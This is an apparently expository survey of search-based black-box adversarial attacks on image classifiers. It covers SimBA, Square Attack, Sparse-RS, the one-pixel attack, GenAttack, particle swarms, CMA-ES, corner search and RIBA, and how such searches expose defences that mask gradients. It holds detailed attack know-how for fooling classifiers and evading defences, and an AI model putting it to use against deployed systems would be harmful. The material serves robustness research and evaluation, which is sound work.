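# Search-based adversarial attacks: cost, starting points, transfer between models and use beyond images

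## What a search-based attack is

A search-based adversarial attack uses trial and error to find an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong. The attacker changes an input slightly, submits it to the model, checks whether the answer moved towards a mistake, keeps the change if it did, and tries again. The attacker needs only the model's answers, not access to its inner workings.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, or within set rules, so that a model gets it wrong. A slight change to an image might make a pixel a shade darker. When changing text or software, the attacker has to preserve the meaning of the sentence or the working of the program. Research on adversarial examples in deep neural networks grew quickly from 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to an image could alter a network's prediction.

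### Goals, budgets and objectives

Most of the vocabulary comes from image classification. In the 2023 review *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues write x for the original image, c(x) for its true label, f for the classifier and δ for the change to the image. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ c(x). A targeted attack succeeds only when f(x + δ) = ŷ, where ŷ is a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. With a thousand classes, a targeted attack has one acceptable outcome, compared with 999 for an untargeted attack.

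The perturbation budget ε is the largest change δ that an attacker may make to an input, written ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p indicates how size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so with values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, an attacker may alter the whole image but no value by more than 8. The ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance, and ℓ₀ counts the altered pixels. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that none of these measures matches human eyesight well. Some attackers have no fixed budget and look for the smallest δ that causes an error. When there is a budget, the attack success rate is the share of inputs for which the attack succeeds within that budget and the permitted number of queries.

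To search at all, an attacker needs a number to push up or down, called the objective. A common choice is the true class's score minus the best other score:

L(x) = s_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of s_k(x)

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "fox". The objective is the difference between the two scores, 0.50. A candidate change brings the scores to 0.61 and 0.27, so the objective falls to 0.34. The model still answers "cat", but the attacker knows the change helped. If the objective falls below zero, the model gets the photograph wrong. An attacker who sees only the label gets "cat" both times and learns much less, so these attackers often start with an image the model already gets wrong and change it to be closer to the original.

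### What the attacker can see and hold

A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker, as most researchers use the term, has only inputs and outputs. Black-box attacks still vary widely. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 of them on image classifiers and sorted them by what each assumes about the attacker.

Their scheme separates attackers who can query the target before the final attempt from those who cannot. A query is one submission of an input to the attacked model, and it is the usual unit of cost. Someone writing malware to evade a victim's scanner may be unable to query it beforehand. Someone who has the model on their own hardware can query it without limit, even if it is sealed in an encrypted enclave. Many real attackers fall between these cases because rate limits, fees and the risk of detection restrict how many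 queries they can make.

A service may return a confidence score for every class, scores for only the k most likely classes, or just the label, as when a face-recognition tool returns "match" or "no match". An attack that uses the scores is called score-based, and one that uses only the label is called decision-based.

Attacks also differ in the data and models the attacker holds. Suya and colleagues grade the attacker's data by how much it overlaps with the target model's training data, and by whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. They treat ready-made models separately, because an attacker who downloads one benefits from its training data without having that data. A surrogate model is any model that the attacker holds and uses as a stand-in for the target.

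Sorting attacks this way reveals gaps in the literature. Many commercial services return only the top few scores, yet Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for that setting. They built another by adapting Square Attack, a score-based random search, and tested both on targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries and only the top class's confidence visible. The adaptation clearly outperformed the older attack as the number of queries grew, but it mostly did worse than SignFlip, a decision-based attack that ignores confidence scores. An attacker can always ignore a score, so the extra information cannot have made the task harder. The methods for using it were poor, which is a good reason not to rank attacks by access alone.

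### The loop

In its plainest form, with the objective above, a search-based attack runs like this:

1. Choose a starting point x₀. It may be the original image, the image with some noise added, or something else entirely.
2. Draw a candidate x′ from the proposal distribution, which is the rule for picking what to try next, and trim it to fit the perturbation budget.
3. Submit x′ to the model.
4. Compute L(x′) and compare it with L(xₜ), the value for the current input.
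5. If L(x′) is lower, set xₜ₊₁ = x′. Otherwise keep xₜ. Stop when the model errs or the queries run out, and return to step 2 if neither has happened.

Among the many variants, a genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best, while particle swarm optimization moves each candidate towards good positions that it or its neighbours have already found. If the attacker sees only the model's labels, the test in step 5 becomes whether the candidate is still misclassified and closer to the original. In all of these variants, the model's response to a candidate determines whether that same candidate is kept.

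Gradient attacks work differently. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*, give the simplest, the fast gradient sign method, as

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry for every pixel value, and the entry's sign shows which way to move that value to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size α and clips the result back into the budget each time. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and one backward pass through the network gives the slope for all of them. A searcher with access to scores learns from one query how one combined change turned out. Most of what makes search expensive follows from this gap.

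An attacker without access to the gradient can try to estimate it. For pixel value i, the estimate is [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h, where eᵢ changes that value alone and h is a small step. This takes two queries per value, or 301,056 for one full gradient at the size just mentioned, so later work has focused on estimating the gradient from fewer, better-chosen directions. The attacker averages the scores from these queries to set the next step, and doesn't consider x + h·eᵢ itself as the next input. Suya and colleagues report that gradient estimation does better on deep networks when the aim is the smallest possible perturbation, while gradient-free methods tend to do better when the perturbation budget is fixed, especially in ℓ∞. Gradient-free methods also work on models such as decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

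Two other families also lack the loop. In a generative attack, the attacker trains a network to produce perturbations, then makes each adversarial example with one pass through it. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker makes the example on a surrogate model and sends it to the target, hoping it works there too. The attacker gets no feedback from the target to guide another try. Whether a hybrid counts as search-based depends on how it uses its queries. In FTQ-PSO, which Zhang and colleagues describe, a generative network makes the first perturbation and a particle swarm then searches over that network's inputs, so the second stage counts.

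### Borderline cases

Evolution strategies cause the most trouble. One of them, natural evolution strategies (NES), sounds like a search and begins like one. It draws n random directions uᵢ from a Gaussian distribution, queries the model at each x + σuᵢ, and computes

g = (1/nσ) Σ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

It then moves x against g. On average, g equals the gradient of a smoothed objective, the mean of L over a Gaussian cloud of width σ around x. Every candidate goes into the sum, including the poor ones, and none becomes the next x. The method therefore estimates a gradient, despite its evolutionary name. Suya and colleagues classify it that way, but they put other evolution strategies with the gradient-free attacks. The simplest of those strategies exactly follows the loop, mutating one parent and replacing it only if the child scores better.

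Some strategies fall between search and gradient-based methods. They rank a batch of candidates, discard the worse half and move to the average of the rest. They count as search because a candidate's score can eliminate it, but the distinction is weak, since for small steps the average of the survivors also drifts along the gradient.

Gradient descent with random restarts is not a search-based attack, because it depends on the gradient for every move within each run. The attacker runs PGD from, say, twenty random points within the perturbation budget and keeps the best result, so the search covers only the starting points.

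An attack is still search-based if the attacker owns the model and could have used its gradient, because the term describes only what the attacker does. Searching can be useful even then, because some defences hide or flatten the gradient without moving the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. Wang and colleagues discuss this as gradient masking and note that it generally fails against black-box attacks. A gradient attack may fail on such a model and make it look robust, while a search that doesn't use the gradient can show that the errors are still there.

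### Where surveys draw the line

Surveys classify and name these attacks differently. Wang and colleagues divide digital attacks into gradient-based, constrained-optimization and gradient-free ones, and list search-based and decision-based attacks as separate kinds within the gradient-free group. Zhang and colleagues have five families: single-step, iterative, optimization-based, search-based and generative. Their search-based family includes "heuristic" search, such as genetic algorithms and particle swarms, and "custom" search, which includes Boundary Attack. Boundary Attack is a random walk guided by labels alone, so it would count as decision-based in Wang and colleagues' 2023 scheme. Zhang and colleagues also call query attacks "gray-box" and use "black-box" only for transfer attacks, so the two surveys' terms are not interchangeable.

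| Method | Runs the loop? | Wang and colleagues | Suya and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | Yes | Constrained optimization, in their one example | Gradient-free | Search-based, heuristic |
| Random walk on labels | Yes | Decision-based | Gradient-free | Search-based, custom |
| Gradient estimated from queries | No | Gradient-based | Gradient estimation | Estimation from queries |

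The 2023 survey lists only three search-based attacks, and the selection is rather odd. The first tunes the physical settings of a laser beam by greedy search, which fits the loop well. The second is FeaCP, the feature-wise convex polytope attack of Li, Qi and colleagues, in *Adversarial Adaptive Neighborhood with Feature Importance-Aware Convex Interpolation*, which blends an image with correctly classified images of other classes. The third, HAG, seems misfiled. It attacks systems that find similar images by comparing short binary codes, so the "search" in its description refers to what the target system does. According to Wang and colleagues, HAG uses a smoother activation function to stop gradients from vanishing, which only a gradient-based attack would need. The survey puts an attack that combines a genetic algorithm with a particle swarm under constrained optimization instead of search.

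### From spam filters to image networks

People were probing classifiers with queries well before deep learning. In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a message to get it past another. The following year, Lowd and Meek formalized the problem mathematically in *Adversarial Learning*. They called it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can then submit others and see whether each is blocked.

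The attacker in this set-up wants a low-cost message that gets through the filter, not a full copy of the filter. A cost function measures how far the message departs from what the spammer wanted to send. Lowd and Meek asked when an attacker can always get within a factor k of the lowest possible cost using polynomially many queries. They proved that k can be arbitrarily close to 1 for linear filters with continuous features and linear costs.

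Suppose the filter scores a message by a weighted sum, with weight wᵢ on feature i, and each unit of change in that feature has cost aᵢ. Changing feature i then moves the score by |wᵢ|/aᵢ per unit of cost. The lowest-cost way to evade the filter is to change only the feature with the highest ratio, so the attacker has to find that feature and work out how far to push it. They also gave an algorithm for yes-or-no features and tried their methods on real spam-filtering data. In today's terms this was a decision-based attack that minimizes the perturbation, though a linear filter is a far simpler target than a neural network.

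The attacks that made neural networks' weakness famous, from 2014 on, used gradients, but search-based attacks soon followed. Zhang and colleagues describe several. EA-CPPN used a genetic algorithm with the network's confidence as the measure of fitness. It evolved images from scratch, so there was no original image to perturb. Others used a particle swarm against face recognition, a greedy local search for the pixels that most affected the prediction, or an evolutionary search that changed only a few pixels. Zhang and colleagues say the main obstacle to using such methods in practice is the high number of queries or computations they need.

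### Five claims from 2023

Wang and colleagues devote one paragraph to search-based attacks in the closing lessons of their survey, which draws on more than 180 papers published since 2021. They write that these attacks do not use gradients and limit the size of each step so that the change stays hard to see. They also make five claims about how far the attacks reach, what resources they need and what people use them for. The sources they cite for these claims are uneven.

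1. Search-based attacks are "highly transferable". Transferability is how often an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. The source is the FeaCP paper, offered as an example of the class. Yet the survey's own table of gradient-free attacks does not list transferability among FeaCP's strengths. It does list it for HAG.

2. They "can be extended to other domains beyond image classification". FeaCP is again the example. Elsewhere the survey names sentiment analysis as the other domain, with a reference to a paper on using public social media to study health topics, which is not a paper about attacks.

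3. On more complex datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into a thousand classes, finding the best adversarial example takes "significantly more iterations and more computational cost". The reference is a 2021 paper by Yao and colleagues on adaptive retraining, a defence. The survey's summary of that paper says that its experiments used small datasets only.

4. It can be "difficult to find an appropriate search start point". Here the source at least concerns the subject: a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues on generating adversarial examples by searching along the decision boundary.

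5. At present their main use is in the "initialization or optimization" of other methods for making adversarial examples, which means giving those methods a starting point or tuning them. The example is Square Attack, from a 2020 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues. The wording leaves it unclear whether Square Attack is meant as the helper or as the algorithm receiving help, and neither reading fits easily, because its inventors presented it as a complete attack that works by random search.

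## Searching with the model's confidence scores

Searches that use the model's confidence scores differ in how the attacker proposes the next change and in whether a later step can reverse an earlier one. Reversal matters because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, so a change that lowered the true class's score at the start may hinder the attack a hundred steps later, after the rest of the image has changed.

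The methods fall roughly into three families. A random search makes random changes to a single candidate. A population search keeps several candidates and uses the best ones to generate new ones. A combinatorial search turns the problem into a long list of two-way choices and works through them systematically.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, is about as plain as a random search can be. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it in under twenty lines of code. The attacker begins with the original image and an orthonormal basis, which is a set of directions of length 1 that all lie at right angles to each other. In the simplest basis, each direction changes one colour of one pixel. With a step size α, each round runs as follows:

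1. Draw a direction q at random and remove it from the set.
2. Submit the image with αq added. If the true class's probability falls, keep the change.
3. If it does not fall, submit the image with αq subtracted, and keep that change if it helps.
4. If neither helps, leave the image alone and draw another direction.

The first try often works, so an update takes only 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the changes are at right angles to each other, Pythagoras' theorem gives the size of the total perturbation. T kept changes of size α have a combined ℓ₂ norm of α√T, so 400 changes of size 0.2 give a norm of 4. Halving the step size lets the attacker keep four times as many changes for the same norm.

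Guo and colleagues also tried a basis of smooth, wave-like patterns that spread over the whole image. Adding or subtracting a randomly chosen pattern lowered the true class's probability 98% of the time, compared with 73% for single pixels. On ImageNet, the smooth patterns cut the median number of queries for an untargeted attack from 944 to 582. They can't produce every adversarial example, however. In targeted attacks, they still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

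SimBA's weakness is that the attacker can't undo a step. Each direction is used only once, and the remaining directions are at right angles to it, so no combination of them can cancel the step. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) criticizes SimBA for this and for its small steps.

### Square Attack: overwriting random patches

Square Attack uses almost the whole perturbation budget from the first query. In the ℓ∞ version, every pixel value is always either ε above or ε below the original, except where that would take it outside the valid range. The attacker starts with a pattern of vertical stripes and repeats four steps:

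1. Read the current side length h from a fixed schedule.
2. Pick a random position for a square of h by h pixels, and pick +ε or −ε at random for each colour channel.
3. Set the perturbation inside the square to those values, replacing whatever was there.
4. Submit the result. Keep it if the objective falls, and otherwise restore the previous version.

Each step takes one query. A later square can cover an earlier one, so the attacker can undo any change, but only by chance and only if doing so improves the score.

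The schedule controls p, the share of the image that one square covers. For an image w pixels wide, the square's side length is √(p × w²), rounded to a whole number. Andriushchenko and colleagues start at p = 5% for ℓ∞ attacks, so the first squares in a 224 by 224 image are 50 pixels wide. With 10,000 steps available, they halve p at eight fixed points, and each halving divides the width by about 1.41.

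| Steps completed | Share of image per square | Side length in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.625% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.313% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.156% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.078% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.039% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.020% | 3 |

Large squares make big early gains and small ones refine the result, much as a gradient attack might take shorter steps near the end. Few attacks on ordinary networks run long enough to use the small squares. Against ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, successful attacks took 73 queries on average, and the squares are still 25 pixels wide at that point.

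The attack uses squares because of how convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixel values at each position. A perturbation of ±ε can shift that sum the most when it covers every pixel under the filter. Suppose the filter is 3 by 3 and the attacker may alter 36 pixels. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete filter positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle 10 and a 2 by 18 strip none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the shape closest to a square always contains the most.

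That proof only concerns the largest possible effect on the first layer, and reaching it requires signs that match the filter's weights, which a black-box attacker doesn't know. The paper's experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images is better evidence. With one sign per colour channel, attacks averaged 339 queries when the altered pixels were scattered, 93 when they formed rectangles and 73 when they formed squares. Giving each pixel in a square its own random sign raised the average to 153. Most of the gain therefore comes from changing a compact area uniformly, and the exact shape matters less.

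Under an ℓ₂ budget, all the pixels share one limit, so the attack needs a different kind of step. The attacker picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in the other. This version needed about half as many queries as SimBA with smooth patterns on images where both attacks succeeded. On ResNet-50, it failed on 0.7% of images, compared with 12.7% for SimBA. The two attacks differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from being able to undo a change.

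### Sparse-RS: choosing a few pixels

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) adapted random search to an ℓ₀ budget, which limits only the number of altered pixels, and searched for their positions and colours together. The attacker picks k pixels at random and sets each of their colour channels fully on or fully off. At each step, the attacker returns some of those pixels to their original colours, picks the same number of new ones and colours them at random. The attacker keeps the new set if it lowers the objective. The share of pixels swapped shrinks over time, but any pixel can leave the set at any point.

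By changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image, the search made a VGG network get 98.2% of ImageNet test images wrong and a ResNet 95.8%. The best gradient attack in the same test, with full access to the networks, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. An attacker with less information doesn't usually do better, and Croce and colleagues attribute the result to the discrete choice of 50 pixels out of 50,176. Gradient methods move through a continuous space in small steps, which can make a chosen pixel slightly redder but can't exchange it for one elsewhere in the image.

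The same method handles adversarial patches and frames, where the attacker may repaint a small square or a thin border. For a frame, the positions are fixed, so the search only has to find the colours.

### Differential evolution: the one-pixel attack

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general cycle that population searches follow. The attacker chooses parents according to their fitness, varies them to make children, and picks the next generation from both parents and children. Fitness is a score the attacker tries to maximize, such as the probability of the class the attacker wants.

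The best-known example is the one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The attacker starts with 400 random candidates and makes 400 children per generation by differential evolution. To make a child, the attacker takes three random candidates a, b and c and computes

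child = a + F(b − c), with F = 0.5

If their positions are (10, 12), (20, 8) and (14, 4), the child's pixel is at (13, 14). The same formula sets its colour. (Su and colleagues print b + c, but they describe the formula as the usual one, which uses the difference.) When the candidates are far apart, the differences are large, so the children land far away. The steps shrink without any schedule as the population gathers around good pixels.

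The search compares each child only with the parent at the same position in the list, and replaces that parent only if the child is fitter. A mediocre candidate in a distant corner of the image can therefore survive while better ones multiply elsewhere, which keeps the search from settling too early. Each candidate is a complete attack, so replacing it removes its pixel altogether and leaves no earlier changes to undo.

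Su and colleagues ran up to 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. They report untargeted success rates of 64% to 73% against three networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. For those rates, they used a version of the test set from Kaggle, a competition site, that includes rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged images. On the original test set, under a somewhat stricter procedure, the rates were 23% to 35%. For the higher rates, they also counted an image as fooled if any of nine separate targeted attacks succeeded, which took far more queries than a single run.

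### GenAttack: selection, crossover and mutation

One pixel takes five numbers to describe, while a perturbation of a whole ImageNet picture takes over 150,000. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used a genetic algorithm on the larger problem. Their attack is targeted and runs like this:

1. Make six noisy copies of the original, moving each value by a random amount within the budget.
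2. Query the model on each copy. Its fitness is the log of the target class's probability minus the log of all the other classes' combined probability.
3. If the fittest copy gets the target label, stop. Otherwise carry it into the next generation unchanged.
4. Fill each remaining place with a child of two parents, drawn so that fitter candidates have better odds. Take each pixel value from one parent or the other (crossover).
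5. Add noise to a random share of the child's values (mutation), clip it to the budget and return to step 2.

Each generation keeps the fittest candidate from the previous one, so the search never loses its best attack so far. A harmful change to a pixel disappears when a child inherits the other parent's value for that pixel, or when mutation alters it again. The published crossover formula divides one parent's fitness by the sum of both. Fitness is negative until the target class passes 50%, and when both parents have negative fitness, the formula favours the weaker one. The selection probabilities from step 4 avoid this problem.

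A population of six is small for a genetic algorithm, but it was a reasonable compromise in tests on 20 images. A larger population succeeds in fewer generations but uses more queries in each one. Two refinements helped more. The attacker evolves a 96 by 96 noise pattern and enlarges it to fit the image, and also reduces mutation by a tenth whenever the best candidate goes 100 generations without improving. Together, these refinements cut the median number of queries for a targeted attack on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, from 97,493 to 11,081.

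Alzantot and colleagues emphasize that GenAttack needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO, an earlier attack, on the same network. ZOO is easy to beat because it estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. GenAttack used only 15% and 25% fewer queries than two better gradient estimators from the same year.

### Swarms and covariance adaptation

In a particle swarm, candidates move around instead of breeding. Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might NOT Be Giants*, begin with copies of the image in which random subsets of values have changed. Each copy, or particle, has a position x and a velocity v, which the attacker updates by

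v ← w·v + c₁r₁(g − x) + c₂r₂(b − x)

Here g is the best position that any particle has found, b is this particle's own best, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers, and w, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each term. Each particle keeps some of its previous velocity and is pulled towards the two best positions. Mosli and colleagues use the velocity only to decide whether each pixel value goes up or down, and choose the step length at random.

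A particle moves even if its new position is worse. The attacker records the best positions, and the pull towards them can reverse a bad move. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images but only 82.0% of ImageNet images.

Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) also learns which changes work well together. The attacker draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by score, moves the centre towards the better ones and stretches the distribution along the directions in which they lay. If brightening two areas together keeps helping, later candidates will tend to brighten both. The search doesn't have to keep any single candidate, and the centre can move back if the better candidates in later batches lie in the opposite direction.

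CMA-ES is difficult to use on large images because its table of how each pair of pixel values varies together has about 22.7 billion entries for an image with 150,528 values. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019), divided the image into tiles and gave each tile a single value per colour. A grid of 30 by 30 tiles needs 2,700 values and a table of about 7 million entries. They found that many standard optimizers did poorly, but that three methods did well with tiles: CMA-ES, a variant that needs less computation because it ignores the pairings, and a one-parent evolution strategy. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (2021) compares CMA-ES with two strategies that handle one solution at a time, since evolutionary algorithms can perform very differently on the same problem. A larger comparison of optimizers followed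 in August 2026.

### Evolving the input of an image generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic image. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolved latent vectors of 80 or 100 numbers. They chose a class for the GAN to draw, passed the image to a classifier and selected for vectors whose images scored low for that class or almost equally for the top two classes. Each parent was the fittest of three randomly chosen vectors. Crossover swapped a segment between parents, mutation added noise, and the next generation was selected by fitness from both parents and children.

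With Nesmachnow and Toutouh's better fitness function, 35% of the generated handwritten digits and 75% of the CIFAR-10-style pictures fooled the classifier. These rates are not comparable with the others in this section because they are shares of all the images produced during the search, and because there is no original image and so no perturbation budget. An image also counts as a classifier mistake only if the generator drew the class it was told to draw. The researchers report that a person could classify all of the pictures correctly, but they can hardly have inspected each one, since there were 1.5 million digits alone.

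Evolutionary search found 28% more attacks on digits and 36% more on the CIFAR-10 classifier than a local search with random restarts that used the same latent space and the same number of evaluations. This is good evidence that a population helps when the candidate is a short vector and the fitness is uneven.

### Searching the corners of the box

An ℓ∞ budget lets an attack change each pixel value by anything from −ε to +ε, so the allowed perturbations form a box with one dimension per pixel value. If the model's loss were linear in these changes, the best perturbation would always be a corner of the box, where every value is at one extreme. Neural networks aren't linear, but Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that it mostly ended at corners too, so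 they searched only the corners.

This leaves one two-way choice per value, which is still far too many combinations to try. Moon and colleagues start with coarse blocks:

1. Divide the image into blocks 32 pixels wide. On the 256 by 256 grid they used for ImageNet, this gives 8 × 8 blocks in 3 colours, or 192 choices, all initially set to −ε.
2. Measure how much the loss would rise if each block switched to +ε. Switch the one with the largest gain, and continue while there are gains.
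3. Go back over the switched blocks and return any to −ε if that raises the loss.
4. Split every block into four and repeat on the finer grid, until the model errs or the queries run out.

Step 3 gives the attacker a systematic way to undo choices, whereas Square Attack relies on a random square landing in the right place.

To save queries, the attacker keeps the old gains in a ranked list and remeasures only the top one, rather than remeasuring every block after each switch. If it still beats the next gain on the list, the attacker makes the switch. Otherwise, the block goes back into the list with its new value. This shortcut is sure to find the best switch if gains only shrink as more blocks change, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel example in which submodularity fails. Switching one pixel raises the loss by 0.57, and switching the other afterwards raises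 it by 1.43. The guarantee for submodular problems therefore doesn't fully apply, but the method works well in practice.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, the corner search succeeded on 48.0% of images, slightly more than the 47.2% for PGD, which had access to the gradient. But PGD took only 20 steps, while the search could make up to 20,000 queries. On an ordinary ImageNet network, PGD reached 99.9% and the corner search 98.5%. *GreedyPixel* (2025) is a later, finer-grained greedy black-box attack.

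Tree search is another way to explore two-way choices. Each branch fixes one more block, and the attacker can return to an earlier fork if a branch looks poor. A full tree over 192 blocks has 2¹⁹² endpoints, so practical versions follow only the most promising branches or judge a branch by completing it at random a few times. Tree search is most useful when one choice limits the next. For blocks in an image, the order doesn't matter and the same combination of choices may turn up on many branches, so switching a block back directly is simpler.

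### A learned searcher from 2026

All the attacks described so far propose changes using a rule that is fixed or adapts in a simple way. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, September 2026) introduces RIBA, which trains the rule during the attack. Its "actor" is a bell-shaped distribution over perturbations, with an adjustable mean and spread for each value. Its "critic" is a tiny neural network with six hidden units that predicts how well a perturbation will work.

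Each round, the attacker draws a perturbation from the actor, submits it to the target model and stores the result. The attacker then trains the critic on the stored results 40 times and adjusts the actor 120 times towards perturbations that the critic rates highly. This training doesn't query the target model, so each round uses only one query. The attacker starts from scratch for every image and stops at the target model's first mistake.

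RIBA is a borderline case under the definition used so far. It trains the critic on all the results, and the actor follows the critic's gradient rather than building on perturbations that scored well. This makes RIBA closer to gradient estimation with a small surrogate model trained during the attack. It is still a useful test of how competitive plain random search remains.

RIBA and Square Attack both fooled a ResNet-18 on every CIFAR-10 image, averaging 107 and 147 queries respectively. Results on ImageNet were mixed. On Inception-v3, Square Attack had the lower median (31 queries compared with 66), but RIBA averaged fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images (2,069 compared with 2,779). On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, RIBA had the lower median (79 compared with 102) but the higher average (311 compared with 204). Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on the CIFAR-10 network, where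 it did best, and ran Square Attack with its suggested settings, so the CIFAR-10 result may overstate RIBA's advantage somewhat.

Square Attack still fooled the vision transformer on 99.9% of the images, even though a vision transformer cuts the image into patches instead of sliding small filters over it. Compact, uniform changes are therefore effective beyond convolutional networks. Krone and colleagues suspect that the part of the attack less suited to transformers is the striped start, which was designed for convolutional networks.

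RIBA can also submit perturbations in batches. Submitting eight at a time reduced the number of times the attacker contacted the model from 107 to 24, but increased the total number of queries. A genetic algorithm can also submit a whole generation together, although Krone and colleagues call batching a unique property of RIBA.

### When each family has the advantage

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared one attack from each family on ordinary ImageNet networks, with ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and at most 10,000 queries. The averages cover only successful attacks. The corner-search figures come from Moon and colleagues, who did not test ResNet-50.

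| Attack | Failure rate, Inception-v3 | Average queries, Inception-v3 | Average queries, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 73 |
| CMA-ES with tiles | 0.8% | 630 | 270 |
| Corner search | 1.5% | 722 | not tested |

Random search is the sensible default when the attacker sees scores and has an ordinary ℓ∞ or ℓ₂ budget. Each query tests a complete candidate, and the method has few settings and adapts easily to awkward limits such as a fixed number of pixels. Researchers' comparisons tend to favour their own attacks, but Krone and colleagues, who had an incentive to beat Square Attack, still found it hard to improve on six years after its publication.

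A population of candidates is worth the extra queries when a short list of numbers describes the whole attack, as with one pixel or a latent vector, because a few hundred candidates can then cover the space reasonably well. It also helps when the attacker wants several different attacks or has to balance two aims, such as success and a small perturbation. Dong and colleagues consider evolutionary search particularly useful when changes must also satisfy rules about meaning, structure or function, which are common outside images.

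Combinatorial search suits attacks where the good solutions lie at the corners of the allowed region and the attacker can't tune settings. Its only setting is the initial block size, and Moon and colleagues got similar results with blocks of 32, 64 and 128 pixels. Its lead over Bandits, the better of the two gradient estimators they tested, was wider when the perturbation limit ε was small. At ε = 0.01 it succeeded on 81.3% of images and Bandits on 72.4%, while at 0.05 the rates were 98.5% and 94.9%. The method doesn't extend easily to ℓ₂, where all the pixel values share one limit on total change and there are no corners to search. It also resembles random search, since Square Attack's ℓ∞ version tries the same corners in a random order.

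### Exposing defences that hide the gradient

Some defences, by design or by accident, cause gradient masking, which hides a model's errors from gradient attacks without removing them. According to Alzantot and colleagues, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner analysed nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

In bit-depth reduction, for example, the defender rounds every pixel value to a coarser scale before classifying an image. Removing three of the usual eight bits leaves 32 levels, each covering 8 of the original 256 values. Changing a value within a level doesn't change the classifier's output, so the gradient there is exactly zero. An attacker who estimates the gradient from tiny test steps sees no change either. A search with ε = 0.05 can move a value by almost 13, enough to cross into another level, and it needs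 only the resulting confidence score.

Alzantot and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. GenAttack succeeded on 95% of images against bit-depth reduction and 89% against JPEG compression, which also lacks a usable gradient, though the JPEG test allowed a budget three times as large. ZOO, which estimates gradients, succeeded on 8% and 0%. Against a defence that also adds randomness, they averaged the results of 32 queries per candidate and still succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images. An attacker with full access can instead skip the rounding step when computing the gradient, but must know the step is there.

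Masking can also arise unintentionally. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks on ℓ₂ attacks of size 2.0. PGD left it with 79.6% accuracy after one run and 59.8% after 100 random restarts, while one run of Square Attack left 16.7%. Two other defences seemed effective, leaving digit classifiers with 62% and 71% accuracy after one PGD run. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce those figures to 4% and 5%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced them to 6% and 3%.

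Avoiding the gradient isn't enough, however. On the digit classifier at size 2.0, SimBA left accuracy at 87.6% and SignHunter, another black-box attack, left it at 95.9%. Both were less effective than PGD. SignHunter searches only the corners of a box that fits inside the ℓ₂ budget, and most of the adversarial examples were elsewhere. A failed search may have looked in the wrong place, so it is weak evidence that a model is robust.

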